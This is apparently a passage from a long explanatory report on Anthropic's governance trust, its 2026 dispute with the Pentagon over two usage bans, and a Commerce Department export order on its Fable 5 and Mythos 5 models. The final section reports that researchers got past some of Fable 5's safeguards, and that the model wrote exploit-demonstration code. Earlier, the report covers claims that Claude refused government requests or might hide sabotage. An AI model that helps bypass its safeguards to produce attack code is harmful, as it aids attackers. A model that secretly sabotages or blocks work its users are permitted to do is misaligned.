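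Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, complains that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Trustees don't need technical expertise to choose directors, and eminent people with other careers may find it easier to defy the company, but they will have more trouble telling when a director has misjudged a technical risk.

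The trustees also depend on what the company tells them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Such notice gives the trustees a chance to raise the matter with their directors before a deal closes, whereas the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had no guarantee of being notified.

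### Counting the votes

On 7 October 2026, according to loops, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, represented common shareholders on the board. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him.

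Since the listing, the founders have controlled the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four founders can fill those three seats regardless of how public shareholders vote.

Suppose all four of the trust's board seats are filled, and its directors disagree with the three on the founders' side about releasing a model. The trust's directors would win the vote 4–3, and they could dismiss the chief executive by the same margin. But they would lose if the founders' side persuaded one of them. The trustees can replace a director who changes sides, though probably not before the vote.

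With one seat empty, the vote is 3–3. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would decide the vote on the release. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would leave him in office.

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June. So for at least four months while the company prepared to list, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. The directors may have agreed on everything, but the trustees gave up their strongest position by leaving the seat empty while the company redesigned its voting rights.

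### What the trust has done

The trust is publicly known to have used its formal powers only to make appointments. It is not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed the company's management. It wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company says it will publish such a report every year, although Delaware law requires one only every two years.

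The Trust's appointments have given it some influence over safety. Two of its appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Neither is an AI researcher, but Anthropic stresses that Narasimhan oversaw more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, so he should at least know how to delay a valuable product until the evidence is good enough.

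The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board has also helped an executive join a committee that would normally exclude her. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Who can switch the trust off

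Anthropic can change the trust's powers with the trustees' agreement. Before the listing, the charter allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary common stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders approved.

Anthropic also designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, according to the company's original description. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but the description gave no figures.

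*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This objection is serious even if the shareholders never vote, because trustees who know that investors can abolish the trust may avoid appointing directors whom investors would strongly oppose.

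Anthropic responds that the trust is an experiment the company may need to correct. Its prospectus similarly says that the provisions that apply if the Class T stock disappears "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, directors would have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Leaving a way out of an untested arrangement is sensible, since trustees who elect their own successors could otherwise entrench themselves and make bad decisions indefinitely. But this did not justify keeping the terms secret. Anthropic finally filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

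The main threat to the trust now comes from founders and employees rather than outside investors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the two groups can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Their votes are therefore not tied to personal wealth in the usual way, although a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support.

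The founders have more obvious conflicts of interest. Each owns more than 240 million shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They are also the people the trust most needs to be able to check. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated a board that had the law on its side, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would apparently have a legal right to win. Anthropic's founders did choose to create the trust, and the prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but a safeguard that depends on their continued support is weaker than one they cannot remove.

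The founders' share will expire once most of the founders have left, and the Class E shares will expire with it. The trust should then be at its most powerful.

L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) raises the opposite complaint, that public shareholders have no voice and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. Anthropic concedes much of this in its own risk statements. It warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*) and that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

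The listing gave smaller shareholders one new right: they can sue over the directors' balancing duty if they hold at least $2 million in stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price.

### A hostile bid

Even if a rival bought all of Anthropic's Class A stock, including every public share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors against the founders' wishes. Issuing more shares would not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. After the founders' voting share expires, the trust would still elect most of the board, and the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so a buyer could not replace them all at once.

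Anthropic is therefore very well protected against a hostile bid, mostly by its founders for now and later by the trust. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock gives OpenAI similar protection, although that stock elects OpenAI's whole board.

A deal the founders wanted would be a harder test of the trust. Under Delaware law a merger needs the board's approval, so the trust's four directors could block one. The founders would then have to win over one of those directors or get the employees' help to overrule the trust. Neither would be necessary if a rival hired the researchers instead. An employee who joins a competitor loses any Class E stock, but that stock has no economic value, so losing it would hardly discourage anyone from leaving.

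### An investor that supplies the computers

Amazon and Google each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their Class N shares carry almost no votes, and Rijo reports that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, so on paper neither company can take control.

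Google and Amazon have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

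A supplier could affect safety decisions without threatening anyone. Anthropic's directors, when considering whether to delay a model for more testing, would know that a delay could cost the company revenue it needed for its next payment, or even some of Google's funding. The trust could choose directors willing to accept that loss, but it could not supply the missing money or chips.

Anthropic is still better placed than OpenAI was in November 2023. It buys from several cloud companies, including Microsoft, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay over the following twelve months. It could probably survive a dispute with one supplier for a while, but moving that much computing to other suppliers would be slow. The trust could help Anthropic resist pressure from Amazon or Google only as long as the company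 could withstand the consequences.

### A government order

The trust cannot protect Anthropic from a lawful government order, because the order binds the company whoever its directors are. The trustees could replace their four directors with people determined to refuse, but the new directors would face the same penalties. They could also choose directors willing to challenge the government in court. That might work if the order were unlawful, but judges would decide, and the company might have to comply in the meantime.

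Better drafting would not solve this, because a private charter can set how shareholders' votes count but cannot override a statute. Many people would say that unelected trustees should not be able to overrule a government that voters can remove. However, Anthropic has long warned of AI falling into authoritarian hands, and the trust could do little more than a conventional board could against a government with bad intentions.

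The US government pressured Anthropic in this way twice in 2026, first by shutting it out of defence work and then by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The trust is not known to have played a part in the company's response to either action.

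## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

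### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their dealings with Anthropic is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

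Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed more than its ordinary policy, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

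Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. This objection would weaken as the models improved. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but until recently it would not have had the staff to combine them for millions of people. A promise to obey the law does not answer this objection, because Amodei thought the law was out of date.

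### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. From December to March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

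On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the memorandum gave officials 180 days to comply, and that the Pentagon had originally agreed to Anthropic's terms. The memorandum left Michael little room to compromise on the two bans. Under such a clause only the law limits use, and in secret operations the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows.

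Distrust also grew over the military raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces used Claude through the software company Palantir. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon claimed Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about this use, which Amodei denied. In court, the government relied on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive, but produced no evidence of what the executive had questioned or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

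### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would not let a supplier hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

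It is hard to see how both threats could have been justified, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that the military could not do without it. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

On Thursday Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

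Michael afterwards wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had just described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth at most $200 million over two years. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because many large companies do some work for the military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

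### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had made its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they had agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion is not strong evidence.

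How well a safety layer works depends mostly on who can change it. Google's later agreement with the Pentagon reportedly requires Google to help adjust its filters when the government asks, which makes the filters a weak limit. If OpenAI kept control of its safety layer, the layer might restrict the military more effectively than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of the contract. But OpenAI would then have the same kind of power over military operations that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of wanting.

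Employees of OpenAI and Google signed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But their employers' willingness to supply the Pentagon had weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

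### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA. He was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president compel companies to supply goods and services. The act dates from the Korean War, and Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

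How far Title I reaches depends on what the government demands. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analysed several possible demands.

The mildest is priority access. The president can require that defence contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". If Anthropic were short of computing power, it would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established. A company may normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Priority access would not have helped Hegseth much, because the Pentagon would still have received Claude with the same two bans.

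Second, the government could demand the same model on new terms. The Act also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government could argue that Claude without the bans is the same product, since its weights and abilities do not change. Anthropic could answer that the bans are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies under the Act during the pandemic. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

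The Pentagon could also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions learned in training. The government could argue that the Act allows this because its definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it would have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous laws. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Claude behaves, but courts have not settled this.

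No court has ruled on forced retraining. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help because the general procedural statute the government relied on gave it no such power. The Defense Production Act (DPA) would put the government in a stronger position, since Congress wrote it to compel companies. Even a lawful order might fail, because Anthropic's researchers could resign rather than carry it out.

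The most severe demand the government could make under the Defense Production Act would be for a model's weights. It might argue that weights are "materials" that the president can allocate to the Pentagon. However, the 1950 Act had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress let that title expire in 1953, so a court could reasonably conclude that the remaining powers do not include seizure. No US administration is known to have tried to obtain a model's weights this way.

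The Pentagon would have gained less than it seems by taking the weights of the Claude model it already used. The Pentagon and its contractors were running that model on systems Anthropic could not reach, so they already had much of the practical benefit of having the weights. The main gain would have been the freedom to train the model to stop refusing requests and to make more copies of it.

A company that disobeys an order under the Act risks criminal penalties. Anthropic would therefore probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order within days. But the government may not need to issue an order, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour.

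When Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026. On 22 October Trump invoked part of the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so his administration evidently considers it still in force. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes the most likely basis for this, a stopgap law of 2 September that extended various expiring programmes until 11 December 2026. If that law covers the Act, the power to compel companies will lapse on that date unless Congress renews it.

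### The limits on seizure

The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizing companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 against him, holding that a president's order must be authorized by an act of Congress or the Constitution and that Truman's was not. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

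In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. An order for priority access to Claude would put the president in the strongest position. Seizing the weights would put him close to the weakest, because Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property under the DPA and then let it expire.

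*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic against Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude. The company argued that the president had no authority to give all agencies such an order. Judge Lin rejected this claim because Anthropic had mentioned the laws on government purchasing only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A president evidently has more freedom to tell his own agencies to stop buying a product than to take over a private company.

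The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, so secret model weights probably can too. The weights would be hard to price. Anthropic would still have its own copy and could keep selling access to Claude. Its loss would be small if the government's copy stayed in a secure military system, but enormous if that copy leaked to competitors.

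Compensation would also leave Anthropic's objection unresolved. If Congress authorised the seizure and the government paid a fair price, the takings clause would not prevent it, and the Pentagon could use Claude for the two purposes the company had tried to rule out.

### The two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and filed both cases on 9 March.

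| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government actions at issue | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
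| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

Judge Lin's finding of retaliation rests largely on what officials wrote at the time. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei's public refusal, and both attacked the company's ideology. Before the dispute became public, nobody in the government had recorded any concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, although the company's bans had been in place for two years.

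She also found little evidence of a security risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said that the difference was trust. Yet officials had been discussing since April how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

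The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth had also violated the statute's procedures, and that the statute gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the statute concerns what the supplier does to the product's function, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when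 needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

The fear of refusals deserves more weight than the claim about sabotage. Nobody outside a developer can fully check what a model has learned to refuse, and soldiers might discover a restriction at a critical moment. But the evidence that this had happened was weak. In California, the government relied repeatedly on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic fixed the problem once it found out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority cited past refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved them.

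The majority's reading of the statute is also so broad that any major developer could qualify as a risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, arguing that Congress passed the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

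### Why both can stand, and the appeals

The difference in wording explains most of the conflict. Anthropic can "manipulate" Claude in the D.C. Circuit's sense without being an "adversary" who might "subvert" it. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from many of the same events. Both rulings can still take effect because the courts ruled on different government actions and neither has to follow the other.

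The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for unrelated business. The agencies covered by Judge Lin's ruling, including the Treasury and the State Department, cannot drop Anthropic on the basis of Trump's order, but they can end a contract on ordinary lawful grounds.

The designation under § 4713 has been in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Judge Lin, in California, had blocked the other measures on 26 March. The government appealed against that preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

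On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also objected to the majority's view that Hegseth's procedural errors were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed his decision. This objection seems right, because the majority's reasoning implies that officials have the least need to listen when they have already made up their minds.

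The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

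### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president but have no say in who runs Anthropic, which Amodei leads. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology. Officers answer to civilian leaders, who answer to Congress and the public. A company that keeps the right to decide on some military uses has power without that accountability. An officer under attack also cannot wait for a company's permission. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the bans, but only if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask.

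This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms. It may also justify telling contractors not to build Claude into weapons and other military systems, since a restriction hidden in a component could matter as much as one in a product the Pentagon buys directly. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers.

The best reply is that being elected does not entitle a government to punish a company for refusing a contract. Suppliers often limit what they sell, and a customer that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. Congress, which is also elected, set conditions on when a defence secretary may exclude a supplier as a security risk. Trump and Hegseth announced their decision before anyone had made the required findings. They gave Anthropic no hearing, and the written reasons came several days later. By the standards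 that apply to any change of control, this was poor governance even if the Pentagon was right to reject the two bans.

The punishment may also affect companies outside the dispute. In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties warned that developers will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). There is little direct evidence of this so far. OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to accept the Pentagon's terms anyway, and both say they oppose some of the same uses that Anthropic does.

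Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and its two bans, so the government did not take over the company. But Anthropic's competitors gave the Pentagon the "any lawful use" terms it wanted, and the two bans have little effect if the military can use another company's model for the same purpose. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and voters could remove the legislators who wrote it.

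## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models. Within hours, the models were unavailable to everyone. The department had taken them off the market without buying shares in Anthropic or seizing the models' weights.

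### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

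At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer but kept its older models running. Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June.

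On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

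### How one letter stopped everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It can make a general rule, usually after inviting public comment. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to National Law Review, the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

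Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

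The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an employer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an engineer from India who is on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic would therefore have had to know every user's citizenship and immigration status, and it had no reliable way to check these in real time. A billing address in Ohio does not show whether the customer is an American or a Canadian on a student visa. Many people also used Fable 5 through other companies' software, so those companies would have had to check their own staff and customers. Because the order took effect immediately and a mistake could lead to prosecution, Anthropic could only be safe by shutting the models down. The relief of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole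 organisations, including their foreign employees.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Export law would fit most easily if the controlled item were the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would have blocked hardly any customers, but it would have blocked some of Anthropic's own researchers, perhaps including people it needed to fix the safeguards.

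The government could instead treat the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but most of what people ask Fable 5 for would not. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves, without specifying any dangerous category of answers or any controlled item the answers would help someone build.

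BIS had previously rejected the remaining claim, that letting someone use the model is itself an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it stated that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS had no such power, although Congress sometimes writes laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

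Commerce could reply that using a model can transfer its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with considerable effort, work back from it to the source code. Because distillation takes so many queries, it would also justify limits on heavy users better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

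The worldwide scope is hard to justify too. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order also shut out British and Japanese users. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agency might use an account in London or Tokyo. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence use had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but considers a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

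No court ruled on the order. Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion did. Legion is a US company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It claimed on 23 June that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Courts had considered export controls on encryption software decades earlier, but no ruling prevents BIS from asserting the same power over a hosted model again.

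### The disputed finding

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says other companies also gave warnings. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, so it had reasons to want Fable 5 to succeed. If the Journal is right, Amazon influenced the government's decision to stop Anthropic's main product, even though it had almost no votes as a shareholder.

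Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm Jassy's role when members of Congress asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Lutnick had told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick did not explain how those users would get the models or what they would gain from them.

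David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and that the order was a last resort.

Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few simple flaws, all previously known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7,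 from a Chinese developer.

If those results are right, the order did almost nothing to hinder attackers, because they could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of a cyber weapon.

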